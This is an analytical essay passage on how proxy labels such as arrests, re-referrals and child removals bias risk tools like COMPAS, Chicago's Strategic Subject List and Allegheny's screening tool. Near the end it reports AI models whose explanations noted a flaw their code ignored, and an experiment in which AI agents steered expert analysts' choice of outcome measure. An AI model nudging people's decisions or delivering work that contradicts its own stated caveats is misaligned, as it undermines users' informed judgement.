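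ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (2016) compared the COMPAS risk scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with whether they faced new charges over the next two years. Among those who faced no new charges, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who faced new charges, it had rated 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk. equivant's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the conclusion of racial bias, arguing that the scores had similar precision for both groups. About 63% of the black defendants and 59% of the white defendants with medium or high scores faced new charges. Both sets of figures can be correct, because when one group has a higher base rate of new charges, an imperfect tool with equal precision for both groups will generally have unequal false alarm and miss rates.

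ProPublica described new charges as "the same benchmark used by the creators of the algorithm". The two sides therefore calculated every error rate against the same proxy label, although they disagreed about which rate should be equal across groups. In the hypothetical figures below, two groups of 1,000 people each include 500 who reoffend, and a tool flags 400 people in each group, of whom 300 reoffend. The groups differ only in how many reoffenders the police catch.

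| | Police catch 60% of reoffenders | Police catch 40% of reoffenders |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged people whom police rearrest | 180 | 120 |
| Precision for reoffending | 75% | 75% |
| Precision for rearrest | 45% | 30% |
| False alarm rate for reoffending | 20% | 20% |
| False alarm rate for rearrest | 31% | 35% |

The tool treats the two groups identically, but an auditor with only arrest records would find unequal precision and false alarm rates. With other numbers, arrest records could hide a real difference. So neither ProPublica's figures nor the company's can show whether COMPAS was equally accurate about the crimes that black and white defendants went on to commit.

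*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identifies a separate mistake in ProPublica's analysis. The two-year dataset included too many people who had been rearrested, which inflated both the rearrest rate and the precision of the scores. The false alarm and miss rates were largely unaffected, because the first is calculated only among people who were not rearrested and the second only among people who were.

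### When a useful feature makes decisions worse

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues found that giving a model more information can hurt when it predicts health costs, and they show that label bias can have the same effect when a model predicts arrests. Developers usually assume that extra information is harmless because the model can ignore whatever doesn't help.

Their main example is the neighbourhood where someone lives. Suppose two people have the same arrest record, but one lives where police make many more arrests. That person probably committed fewer crimes, and so will probably commit fewer in future, but is more likely to be arrested again because police still make more arrests there.

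In an invented example, two neighbourhoods each have 1,000 residents, of whom 100 commit ten offences a year and 900 commit one. Each offence has a 20% chance of leading to an arrest in the first neighbourhood and a 5% chance in the second. The table covers only residents arrested at least once last year, and assumes that offending rates and arrest chances stay the same.

| Residents with an arrest last year | Heavily policed | Lightly policed |
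|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 269 | 85 |
| Frequent offenders | 89 (33%) | 40 (47%) |
| Average offences next year | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| Chance of another arrest next year | 43% | 22% |

An arrest in the lightly policed neighbourhood is stronger evidence that someone offends often, because occasional offenders are seldom caught there. But a model that uses neighbourhood to predict arrest will rate residents of the heavily policed neighbourhood as twice as risky.

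Suppose a court can detain 100 of these 354 people and follows the model. If the model uses neighbourhood, the court will choose only people from the heavily policed one and detain about 33 frequent offenders. If the model leaves neighbourhood out, it can't tell these people apart, and choosing 100 at random would detain about 37 frequent offenders. The developer would still think that including neighbourhood improves the model, because about 43 of the 100 people chosen with it would have been rearrested if released, compared with 38 of those chosen without it.

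The result depends on the two neighbourhoods having similar proportions of frequent offenders, but police may patrol an area heavily because it has more crime. If more than about 17% of residents in the heavily policed neighbourhood were frequent offenders, instead of 10%, a person arrested there would be more dangerous than one arrested in the other neighbourhood, and a prediction based on neighbourhood would rank them correctly.

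Zanger-Tishler and colleagues found the same dependence with real arrest data. Using 25,918 felony cases from a large American county, they trained two models to predict rearrest, one on age and past arrests and the other also on whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. They simulated actual offending because it had not been observed. The simpler model predicted crime better when they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend than others of the same age and record. The larger model did better when they assumed that these people were sufficiently more likely to offend. A developer can't tell from arrest records which assumption is true, and so needs outside evidence about crime before deciding which features to include.

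### Whether arrests for violence are a better label

Developers could reduce the problem by predicting only arrests for serious violence. Police find most drug offences by looking for them, so the number of drug arrests depends heavily on where they look. By contrast, a robbery usually has a victim who calls the police and can describe the robber. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) criticises existing tools for counting any new arrest or conviction, including those for drug offences, because this may bias their estimates.

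Some good evidence supports this reply. In a 2021 report for the Bureau of Justice Statistics, Allen Beck compared the race of people arrested in 2018 with the race of offenders as victims described them in a national survey. For rape, robbery and aggravated assault combined, he found no statistically significant difference. The survey is useful because it includes crimes that victims never reported to the police, but it can't cover murder, and victims can describe only attackers they saw.

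*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, 2021) examined how often police arrested the offender in violent incidents they had recorded in 16 states from 2007 to 2016. The size and direction of the racial gap in arrests varied with the characteristics of the crime, and arrest rates differed greatly between places. National totals can therefore match even where the label is biased locally, which matters because courts use the tool locally. The data also omit crimes that nobody reported.

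The case for a violence label is still fairly strong, but violent rearrests are less common, which makes them harder to predict with useful precision. By ProPublica's count, only 20% of the people whom COMPAS predicted would commit violent crimes did so. In a 2010 California validation study, which the Wisconsin court cites, the general risk score reached 0.70, the conventional standard for ranking accuracy, but the violence score did not. A developer who chose the label with the better accuracy figure would therefore choose general rearrest, which is more exposed to differences in policing.

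### Youth, sex and what a prediction can justify

A tool can predict violence correctly and still give a judge a poor reason to lengthen a sentence. Stevenson and Slobogin (2018) make this argument about age in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*. Using 4,020 cases from Broward County, they partly reconstructed the COMPAS violence score by measuring how much of the variation in scores different characteristics could explain.

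| Characteristics used to explain the violence score | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| Age | 57% |
| Criminal history and current charge | about 20% |
| Sex and race | 10% |
| Age and number of prior arrests | 68% |
| All of the above | 72% |

These are shares of the variation in scores, not in violence. Age may also stand in for characteristics that the formula may use directly but the data lack, such as unemployment. Stevenson and Slobogin reply that this makes little practical difference, because young people end up with much higher scores either way. They add that 18-year-olds scored on average twice as high as 40-year-olds, but the ratio means little because the raw scores were negative and the researchers had added five to each to make them positive. Adding ten would have produced a different ratio.

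Like COMPAS, other risk assessment tools give heavy weight to youth. On Virginia's worksheet for fraud and larceny, being 18 instead of 50 adds 21 points to a defendant's score, while having three or more adult felony convictions adds 15. The Public Safety Assessment, a widely used pretrial tool, adds two points for youth, the same as for three or more violent convictions.

Young people commit more violent crime, so age is a valid predictor. But American law treats youth as a reason for leniency. The US Supreme Court has barred the death penalty and mandatory life sentences without parole for crimes committed before age 18, partly because adolescents' impulsiveness, which also raises their risk of reoffending, makes them less to blame for what they do.

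Stevenson and Slobogin compare two imaginary defendants. James is 18 and faces a charge of marijuana possession, with a similar charge pending and one missed court date. Carl is 40, faces a charge of aggravated assault, and has convictions for armed robbery and selling cocaine. COMPAS could well give them the same violence score. A judge who sees only "high risk" may take the label as a judgement on character, which would be fair to Carl but not to James. The judge might reduce James's sentence because he is young, then unknowingly increase it because of a risk score that his youth had raised.

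They propose telling judges which three factors contributed most to each score. This would help, because many judges don't know how the tools work. In a survey of Virginia judges, only 29% said they were very familiar with the state's instrument. But a judge who knows that youth accounts for a score still has to decide how to weigh danger against blame, which depends on what the sentence is for. If a judge is deciding only whether someone is safe to release before trial, blame matters much less.

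Sex raises a similar question, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis argued that a sentencing court had violated his right to due process by considering a COMPAS score that took his sex into account. MPR News' *Wisconsin Supreme Court allows offender risk test that considers gender* (2016) reports that both sides agreed men reoffend more often on average. The court concluded that including sex made the tool more accurate, and that Loomis hadn't shown that the judge relied on sex in sentencing him.

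The difference between men and women is probably not just a product of policing, since victims also describe most violent attackers as men. Leaving sex out would make the tool overestimate a woman's risk, because it would give her the average for men and women with her record. But accuracy alone can't justify using a trait. In *Buck v. Davis* (2017), the US Supreme Court ruled for a Texas prisoner whose jury had heard an expert testify that being black made him more likely to be violent. The court treated punishing someone for his race as unacceptable in itself, and did not ask whether the statistic was right.

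A more accurate label would not settle either question. The same difficulty arises in Heller's first question about signature strikes. Being young or male makes someone more likely to be violent, and in a war zone more likely to be a fighter, but it isn't something the person has done.

### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

The first version of the Chicago police's Strategic Subject List, in March 2013, estimated who was likely to be murdered. It used how often police had arrested a person alongside someone who was later murdered, and how many such links the person had through someone else. Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology calculated the scores, and police staff adjusted the results to produce a list of 426 people.

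Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, evaluated this version for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. Police came to treat a prediction that someone would be a victim as a reason to investigate that person. District commanders received the names with almost no instructions, and most told their officers to visit the people listed or approach them if they noticed them. In one district, an officer and someone from a charity warned people that they were in danger, but in meetings senior officers sometimes suggested finding ways to detain them for longer.

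The police refused to assign people to the list at random, so the researchers compared listed people with unlisted people who had similar scores. They weighted a pool of 17,754 people with links to murder victims so that it resembled the listed group in age, arrest history and police contact. The weighted pool provided about as much statistical information as an unweighted sample of 273 people.

Over the following year, people on the list were neither more nor less likely than the comparison group to be shot or murdered, but they were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. This estimate rests on nine arrests in the listed group, and its standard error gives a range of about 1.2 to 6.7. The researchers tested five outcomes, which raises the chance that one would appear significant by luck. The finding is suggestive, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

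The list might have provoked violence, or the police might have become more likely to arrest listed people for shootings. The researchers favour the second explanation. Listed people had more contact with police, but this didn't account for the arrests, and the police said that after a shooting they checked the list for suspects. An arrest made because of a high score would then enter the data as evidence that the score was right.

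The predictions had little practical value. Three of the 426 people on the list were murdered during the year, about twice the rate among other people with links to murder victims. But more than 99% of the people listed were not murdered, and more than 99% of the city's 405 murder victims were not on the list.

Later versions predicted whether someone would become a "party to violence" within 18 months, meaning either the victim or the offender in a shooting. The label covers both people who need protection because they are likely to be shot and people who may need to be stopped because they are likely to shoot someone. In the RAND study, 29 people on the original list were either victims of a shooting or arrested for one. Nine were arrested, so at least 20 were victims. A police officer who treated everyone on the list as a likely gunman would have been wrong about most of those 29 people.

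By July 2018, 399,412 people had scores, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department’s Predictive Risk Models* (2020). The models scored everyone arrested in the previous four years, even for a minor offence, but not gunshot victims who had never been arrested, because the police had no personal identification number for them. Younger people scored higher, and the features included arrests that had not led to a conviction.

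The police used the scores to choose people for offers of social services, and as one possible criterion for a programme that sought tougher prosecution of repeat offenders. From March 2015, officers mentioned the scores in arrest reports. The inspector general found that some staff badly misunderstood what the scores meant. One commander estimated that about 95% of people with a score were gang members or associates, and another officer said all of them were gang members. The department's own data listed 16.3% as confirmed members.

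The department reported results that sounded much better than RAND's. According to Chicago magazine, it said in May 2016 that three-quarters of that year's shooting victims and 80% of people arrested over shootings were on the list. If being on the list meant having any score, a list of everyone with a criminal record would have done about as well, since RAND had found that 79% of murder victims in 2013–14 already had a criminal history. The developers reported a more impressive result for a later model, with 29% of the 400 highest-ranked people involved in gun violence within 18 months, but neither RAND nor the police evaluated versions 2 to 5.

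*Patrolling the Future* (2020), an undergraduate thesis, compared court outcomes for people just inside and just outside the eligibility boundary for the list. It found that those who were eligible were 2.07 times as likely to be found not guilty of all charges. People with earlier drug arrests accounted for the result. One plausible explanation is that police arrested them on weaker evidence. If so, the list was adding arrests without an offence to the records that later models would use.

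Chicago ended the programme on 1 November 2019, shortly after its federal grant expired. The inspector general found the scores unreliable, partly because the police had not updated them for nearly two and a half years. The inspector general also advised that any successor programme should distinguish arrests from convictions and potential victims from potential offenders.

### How patrols shape the next prediction

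The same circularity can affect predictions about places. In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated what would happen if police in Oakland, California, used an algorithm to decide where to look for drug crime. They first estimated where people used drugs by combining a synthetic population of the city with a national survey of drug use. Estimated use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland, but the police had recorded most drug crimes in a few mainly non-white, low-income neighbourhoods.

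Lum and Isaac then gave these records to a published algorithm from PredPol, a company that sold crime forecasts to police forces. It selected many of the same neighbourhoods. Black residents would have been exposed to the resulting patrols at about twice the rate of white residents, although the survey implied similar rates of drug use. Next they assumed that patrols would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to the data. The algorithm then predicted increasingly high odds of crime in the places it had already chosen. Crimes it missed elsewhere could not correct its predictions, because police don't record drug crimes on streets they don't visit.

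The simulation shows that feedback can happen but doesn't establish that it happened in Oakland. Drug use in private homes is different from street dealing, which residents may want police to address. PredPol said it didn't use drug crimes in its forecasts. Feedback should be weaker for burglary, because victims report burglaries whether or not an officer is nearby.

A field trial somewhat supports this defence. Jeffrey Brantingham, Matthew Valasik and George Mohler (2018) compared days on which Los Angeles police followed an algorithm's forecasts with days on which they followed their analysts' forecasts. They found no significant difference in the racial make-up of the people arrested. Two of the researchers had helped to found PredPol, though the days were assigned at random. The trial compared the algorithm with existing practice, so it can't rule out a bias common to both, and it wasn't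 designed to track how arrests affect forecasts over many years.

Risk scores for individuals have a related problem when a high score leads to prison, because prison changes the person's opportunity to be rearrested.

### Current law and practice

American courts may still use these tools at sentencing. *Loomis* allows it in Wisconsin, as long as the score doesn't determine the severity of the sentence or whether the offender goes to prison. Reports must also include warnings that COMPAS's formula is secret, that some studies have questioned whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk, and that nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population. The required warnings omit the fact that COMPAS predicts recorded events instead of crimes. Some other states require judges to receive or consider risk assessments.

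Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction is based solely on profiling or on assessing their personality traits. The Act's preamble gives nationality, place of residence, number of children and type of car as examples of such characteristics. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

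The ban's scope depends heavily on the word "solely". A system that used only age and address to select strangers for investigation would be banned. A tool like COMPAS also uses a person's criminal record, and a judge considers other evidence, so its developer could argue that the ban doesn't apply. The ban covers predictions about people, so most forecasts about places fall outside it.

Tools that assess the risk of reoffending without relying solely on profiling fall into the Act's "high-risk" category. The rules for that category address the label more directly than the ban does, because they require developers to examine their data for bias and to state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. A developer would have to say whether an arrest is meant to represent a crime, though the Act doesn't specify what evidence would be enough.

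Britain is outside the EU and has no equivalent ban. In April 2025 Statewatch, a civil liberties group, published documents about a Ministry of Justice study originally called the Homicide Prediction Project. Researchers were using police and government data on 100,000 to 500,000 people to look for characteristics associated with a higher risk of committing murder. The ministry said the work was for research only and used data only on people with at least one conviction. Statewatch argued from the documents that the data also covered people without convictions, including victims. The documents listed categories of data that included the age at which someone first appeared in police records as a victim, and markers for mental health, addiction and self-harm.

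Homicide is a much better label than rearrest for any crime, because police learn of most killings and solve a large majority of them. But homicide is rare. Suppose 250 of 500,000 people will kill someone, and a model finds half of them with a false alarm rate of 1%. It will correctly flag 125 people and wrongly flag about 5,000, so only about 2.4% of the people it flags will kill someone. The proposed health markers might improve this, but using them could also make people reluctant to tell a doctor or police officer that they had harmed themselves.

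## Removal and re-referral used as measures of harm to a child

When someone phones the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff have to decide whether to investigate the family. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has helped them by giving each call a risk score. The staff want to know whether a child will come to harm, but most abuse and neglect happens at home and leaves no record. The tool's developers therefore trained it to predict whether someone phones about the child again and whether the county removes the child from home. The county records both outcomes, but its own decisions also affect them.

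### The hotline decision and the score

Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate every report of abuse or severe neglect. The tool covers the remaining reports, which concern problems ranging from inadequate housing to poor hygiene, according to NCJA's *Child Welfare and AI Debate Mirrors Criminal System's Struggle*. Staff can "screen in" such a report, which opens an investigation, or screen it out. Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2017) report in *Developing Predictive Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* that the county screened out 52% of these reports between April 2010 and May 2016.

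The software looks up everyone named in a call, including parents, other children and the alleged perpetrator. Its developers tested more than 800 variables for the first version and kept 112. Their data covered earlier child welfare reports, jail, juvenile probation, mental health and addiction treatment, welfare benefits and neighbourhood poverty. The second version, which replaced the first in late 2018, uses birth records and the allegation itself but no longer uses benefits data.

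The tool scores each child from 1 to 20, and each score covers 5% of past records, so scores of 18 to 20 belong to the top 15% of children. Staff see only the highest score among the children on a call. Because one high-scoring child is enough, 24% of calls fell under the county's high-risk rule in 2019.

Under the current rules (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024), a score of 18 to 20 makes investigation the default if a child under 16 lives in the household. A score of 1 to 12 makes screening out the default if all the children are at least seven. Supervisors can override both defaults. In 2019, screening out was the default only if the score was below 11 and all the children were at least 12, so the default now applies to many more calls.

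### Why neither label is abuse

The first version combined two models. One predicted whether the county would place the child outside the home within two years if it investigated. The other predicted *re-referral*, meaning another report about the child, within two years if the county didn't investigate. Staff saw whichever score was higher.

A re-referral means that someone, such as a neighbour, teacher or relative, phoned the county again because they were worried about a child or wanted to appear worried. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019), in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, explain that high scores could reflect custody disputes in which people phoned repeatedly about the same issue. Predicting re-referral also overrepresented Black children, and staff found the calls it ranked highly less and less worth investigating. The developers dropped re-referral prediction from the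 second version of the tool.

Placement is better evidence of danger because a judge has to order the removal. But it's still a decision about a child, not something a parent did. Two children in equal danger will have different labels if one child's caseworker finds a safe way to keep the family together and the other's doesn't. If nobody investigates a child's abuse, the child will usually have no placement on record.

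The developers had considered more direct labels, but deaths and critical injuries from maltreatment were too rare. They found only 21 children who had died or been critically injured this way more than 50 days after a call, and the county had screened out 10 of those calls. The developers also rejected official findings of maltreatment because these didn't have a very meaningful definition for this type of report. In 2019 the developers acknowledged that the model might be predicting how the child protection system responds to families instead of the underlying danger.

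### Selective labels and the counterfactual target

Among children referred between 2010 and 2014, the county removed from their homes within two years 13% of those it had investigated and 5% of those it had screened out. The investigated children may have been in more danger to begin with, but the county also has to investigate a family before it can ask a judge to remove a child. It presumably removed the 5% after investigating a later report.

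*Selective labels* are outcomes that an institution can observe only for people about whom it made a particular decision. For example, a tax agency can observe penalties only for people it audited. The second version of the tool had to learn to predict placement from the 45,801 records, out of 82,211, in which the county had investigated. It now scores every call, including types that staff seldom investigated.

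It also predicts what will happen if the county investigates, but staff need to know what will happen if the county doesn't. The counterfactual target is the expected value E[Y(0) | X], where Y(0) is the outcome a child would have if staff screened out the call and X is the features on record. A model trained on all past records estimates E[Y | X], where Y is the actual outcome. That estimate mixes children whom the county investigated with children whom it didn't.

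The hypothetical figures below show why mixing them can be dangerous. Investigation protects most children in group A, perhaps because their parents accept treatment for addiction, but does nothing for the children in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Children harmed if screened out | 60% | 20% |
| Children harmed if investigated | 10% | 20% |
| Calls investigated in the past | 900 | 200 |
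| Children harmed, all records | 150 (15%) | 200 (20%) |
| Children harmed, screened-out calls only | 60 of 100 (60%) | 160 of 800 (20%) |

A model trained on all the records ranks group A as safer because past investigations helped those children so much. If the county can investigate 1,000 calls and follows this model, it will investigate group B instead of group A, and 800 children will come to harm, compared with 300 if it investigated group A. The wrong ranking would still appear correct when tested on old records.

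A model trained only on the screened-out calls would rank the groups correctly. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) sets out three assumptions under which this approach works in general. Investigating one family must not affect another family's outcome. Every kind of call must have some chance of being screened out. And the data must include everything that influenced both the screening decision and what would have happened without an investigation.

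Nobody can test the last assumption. If staff had screened out calls in group A only when the caller sounded unworried, those 100 children would probably have been safer than the other 900, and 60% would be too low an estimate for the group. Coston and colleagues think the assumption is reasonable for Allegheny because the records include the allegations and the staff's own ratings of risk and danger, which cover most of what staff use to decide.

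By this standard, the re-referral model that the county dropped was designed correctly, because it predicted what would happen after a call was screened out. But another phone call is a poor measure of harm. Removal, which the county still predicts, is a better measure, but the county can observe it only after a call is screened in.

### Observational and counterfactual models compared

Coston and colleagues examined the size of the problem using more than 30,000 calls to the Allegheny hotline. They trained an "observational" model on all the calls and a "counterfactual" model on only the screened-out calls. Both models predicted re-referral within six months, which the county records whether or not it investigates.

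Which model looked better depended on the test. The observational model did better when the researchers compared predictions with the recorded outcomes, as developers normally do. The two models seemed equally good on screened-out calls alone. The counterfactual model did better under *doubly robust* estimation, which predicts what would happen to each child if the county did not investigate, then corrects these predictions using the screened-out calls. The correction gives more weight to screened-out calls that resemble those the county usually investigates. The method works if either the prediction of outcomes or the model of how staff screen calls is right.

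In simulated data, where the researchers knew the true answer, the doubly robust test came closest to it and the normal test picked the wrong model. They didn't know the true answer for the real children, so they also checked how well each model identified those the county later placed outside the home.

| Test against later placement | Observational model | Counterfactual model | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
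| Ranking accuracy | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Placed children found when half of calls are investigated | about 50% | 73% | 50% |

The observational model was no better than chance. The counterfactual model was clearly better, but still weak at 0.62. This check relies on social workers having placed the right children, so it compares one proxy with another. It also doesn't test the tool the county uses, which learned directly from placements and predicted them with a ranking accuracy of 0.76.

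The choice of target can also change the result of a fairness audit. Coston and colleagues describe a school where only boys can attend tutoring, and every tutored pupil passes. A model that perfectly predicts who would fail without a tutor will seem to raise more false alarms about boys, because some of the boys it flagged were tutored and passed. In the Allegheny data, the counterfactual model looked unfair by race when the researchers used recorded outcomes, because the county had investigated Black families more often, which had reduced their recorded risk. Under the doubly robust test, the model's risk estimates were accurate for both Black and white children.

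The county already uses a counterfactual target in another tool, which helps it choose who gets supportive housing. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment* (2026) describes an update to the tool that was trained only on applicants who didn't receive housing, with more weight on those who resembled the people who did. The score therefore estimates someone's risk if the county doesn't house them.

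The update also corrected the choice of labels. The earlier version predicted jail bookings, psychiatric hospital stays and frequent emergency room visits, but not homelessness, which it ranked with an accuracy of only 0.54. Homelessness now makes up half of the score, and that accuracy has risen to 0.68. The new label is still a proxy, since it records contact with shelters and outreach workers and would miss someone sleeping on a friend's sofa.

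The same correction wouldn't work for the child welfare tool with its present label, because the county can hardly place a child without first investigating the family. A jail, by contrast, records a booking whether or not the county housed the person.

### What hospital records show

The best evidence for placement as a proxy comes from outside the agency. The developers linked the county's referrals with records from Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh, which most of the county's children use. The Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Hospital Injury Encounters of Children Identified by a Predictive Risk Model* covers 47,305 children referred between April 2010 and May 2016, and compares those in the top 5% of placement risk with those in the bottom half.

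| Children treated in hospital, per 100 | Top 5% of scores | Bottom 50% of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 14.5 | 4.9 |
| Injury from abuse | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Suicide attempt or self-harm | 1.0 | 0.1 |

This is a much stronger test than comparing the score with more placements. If the tool had learned only which families the county tends to break up, there would be no obvious reason for its scores to predict which children end up in hospital. A doctor can treat a broken arm without knowing what the hotline staff decided. But the two kinds of record aren't completely independent, because medical staff also report suspected abuse to the hotline, and knowing a family's history may make a doctor more likely to record an injury as abuse.

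Poorer families might also take children to an emergency department for injuries that other families would take to their own doctor. The researchers used cancer as a check and found no association with the score, but a child with cancer needs a hospital whatever the family's income, so this doesn't rule out differences in how families deal with minor injuries. An earlier breakdown by Vaithianathan and colleagues is more convincing, because it found that children who scored 20 were 17 times as likely as those who scored 1 to have had hospital treatment for an assault, but only 1.4 times as likely for an accidental fall. If the difference came mainly from how readily families use hospitals, the ratio for falls should be similar.

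That breakdown included injuries from before the referral, some of which may have led to the referral. In 2019 the developers also reported results for treatment after a referral, comparing children who met the high-risk rule with everyone else. The table gives the odds ratios, where 1 means no association.

| Hospital treatment after referral | Black children | Other children |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.41 | 1.89 |
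| Injury from abuse | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide attempt or self-harm | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer | 0.90 | 1.68 |

These associations are weaker, partly because the high-risk group is larger and so less extreme. They are also weaker for Black children in every injury category. The Centre for Social Data Analytics suggests that the child protection system may be underprotecting white children. The same pattern could arise if the county removed Black children at lower levels of danger, and either would be label bias.

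The cancer check also failed for children who weren't Black. Their odds ratio was 1.68 (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 2.43), which is hard to dismiss, although one such result among several comparisons could be due to chance.

Even among children with scores in the top 5%, about 98 in 100 had no hospital treatment for abuse. Most neglect doesn't put a child in hospital, so that figure isn't a false alarm rate. But a caseworker shouldn't read a score of 20 as a finding that someone has hurt the child.

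### Poverty and contact with public services

Critics say the tool mostly measures how poor a family is and how much contact it has had with public services. *The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026), an advocacy newsletter, calls every input to such tools a proxy for being "poor, disabled, or already surveilled". A mother treated for addiction through a public programme leaves a record that the county can use, while one who pays a private clinic may not. The county removed benefits data from the second version, but its reason was that the records had changed and no longer matched the older data.

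Contact with services could affect the label as well as the score. A family that sees social workers and clinic staff every week meets more people who may report it, much as people in heavily policed neighbourhoods are more likely to be arrested again. The second version does not predict reports directly, but a placement still normally begins with a report.

The county replies that its staff were already using the same records, only less consistently. According to an older version of Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page, before the tool, staff screened out 27% of the highest-risk cases and investigated 48% of the lowest-risk ones. If risk here means the model's own scores, these percentages show that staff decisions often differed from the scores, but not which were right. An ethical review commissioned by the county concluded that the tool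 was appropriate, mainly because it was more accurate than the alternatives.

In its 2024 review, the county also cites a study by Katherine Rittenhouse and colleagues as evidence that the tool reduced racial disparities. The study used referrals unaffected by the tool as a comparison. Among the highest-risk referrals, the gap between the shares of Black and white children whom the county investigated fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points. Among investigated children, the gap in removal rates fell from 4.3 to 1.2 points.

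Those large reductions count against the claim that the tool made racial disparities worse. They don't address the criticism about poverty, since the county could treat poor Black and poor white families alike while investigating both too often. Also, treating children with the same score alike is fair only if the scores mean the same thing for Black and white children, and the hospital figures give some reason to doubt that they do.

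The hospital figures are also inconclusive. Poverty may raise the risk of injury, so a score that measured only poverty could still predict some hospital visits. Researchers could learn more by comparing high-scoring and low-scoring children from equally poor families. If the high scorers still had far more injuries from abuse, the tool would be detecting something beyond income.

### How staff use the score

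Hotline staff don't always follow the tool. During its first year, a software fault displayed wrong scores for some calls. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues, whose study the county summarises, found that staff decisions matched the correct scores better than the displayed ones. From December 2016 to November 2018, staff followed only 61% of the flags for automatic investigation, the tool's strongest recommendation, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019).

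The software fault is good evidence that people can catch a miscalculated score, because they can read the family's records and hear what the caller says. It's weaker evidence that they can catch an error in the label. A score inflated by years of contact with public services will match the family's file, because the file records the same contacts.

Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analyses transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers ignored middling scores and focused on very high or very low ones. When a score contradicted their decision, they tended to explain it away, saying the algorithm relied too much on history and lacked context. They were unlikely to change the decision, which limits both the harm and the good the scores can do.

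Allegheny prevents one kind of circularity by hiding the score from the investigators who visit families. A high score can lead to an investigation, but it can't directly influence the investigator's judgment about removing a child.

The official evaluation, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019), counts a decision to investigate as accurate if the agency takes further action afterwards, and a decision to screen out as accurate if nobody reports the child again within two months. Screening out a neglected child would therefore count as accurate if nobody made another report in that time.

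The county still uses the tool. On an older web page, it said that a higher score meant a greater chance of "future out-of-home placement". On its current *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services says that the score estimates the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". The county has therefore replaced the proxy label with the property that matters in its public description, although its 2024 review still describes the model as predicting court-ordered removal.

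PMC Intelligence Desk reports that a federal inquiry into possible disability discrimination by the tool has been open since 2022 without public findings. Meanwhile, the federal government has offered child welfare agencies up to ten grants of $400,000 to $600,000 each to try predictive analytics.

### Whether language models choose the right target

Agencies that build such tools may now ask a language model to write the code. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) tested whether 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic would detect that past decisions had affected the recorded outcomes. They gave each model a description of a prediction problem, a list of variables and ten rows of data, and asked for Python code and an explanation. The intended target was always the outcome without an intervention.

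The researchers repeated each request 30 times at seven levels of guidance and collected 9,240 responses. The table shows how often the code suited the intended target. The "basic" request did not state the target, while "context" added a plain-language explanation of how the intervention affects outcomes and how people would use the predictions.

| Setting and intended target | Older models, basic | Older models, context | Newer models, basic | Newer models, context |
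|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child welfare: re-referral within six months if screened out | 0% | 51% | 23% | 100% |
| Healthcare: cost of care without a care management programme | 0% | 57% | 2% | 99% |
| Employment: earnings without job training | 20% | 51% | 78% | 99% |

The newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, almost always chose correctly once they had the context. In the basic request, the user arguably did ask for code that predicted the recorded outcome, but an analyst who doesn't know about the problem is likely to write the same kind of request. The models may have scored high on employment because they were familiar with the dataset, which researchers have used for decades to study the effects of interventions.

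The same mistake matters more when it affects a larger share of cases. Only about 0.9% of the patients had enrolled in the care management programme, so including them would usually change the predictions little, but Allegheny investigated about half of its calls, so including the investigated calls could reverse the ranking, as in the example of groups A and B.

In 57% of the newer models' child welfare responses to the basic request, the explanation mentioned that screening decisions affect outcomes, but the code didn't account for this. Most of these responses included a warning that the code didn't estimate what the risk would be without an investigation. For the warning to help, an analyst would have to read it and act on it, but Zhang and Coston cite an experiment by Anthropic in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly assigned to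 favour.

Telling the models exactly what to do produced suitable code in at least 99% of responses, but it didn't make them state the assumptions behind the code. When the request told them to train only on people who hadn't received the intervention, the newer models named a necessary assumption in only 21% of responses. The code also predicts whatever label the analyst supplies, so even with perfect instructions it was predicting phone calls in the child welfare task and medical bills in the healthcare task.

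## How a proxy label can be tested and corrected

Testing a proxy label requires evidence that wasn't used to produce it. The best source is an *audit sample*, in which an institution picks people at random, finds out whether each one has the property that matters, and compares the results with the classifier's labels. The classifier's own confidence score can't replace this check. In 2021, an experimental US Air Force targeting system had a confidence score of 90% but was right only about 25% of the time in real conditions, according to a general quoted in Military Times.

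### Auditing a random sample

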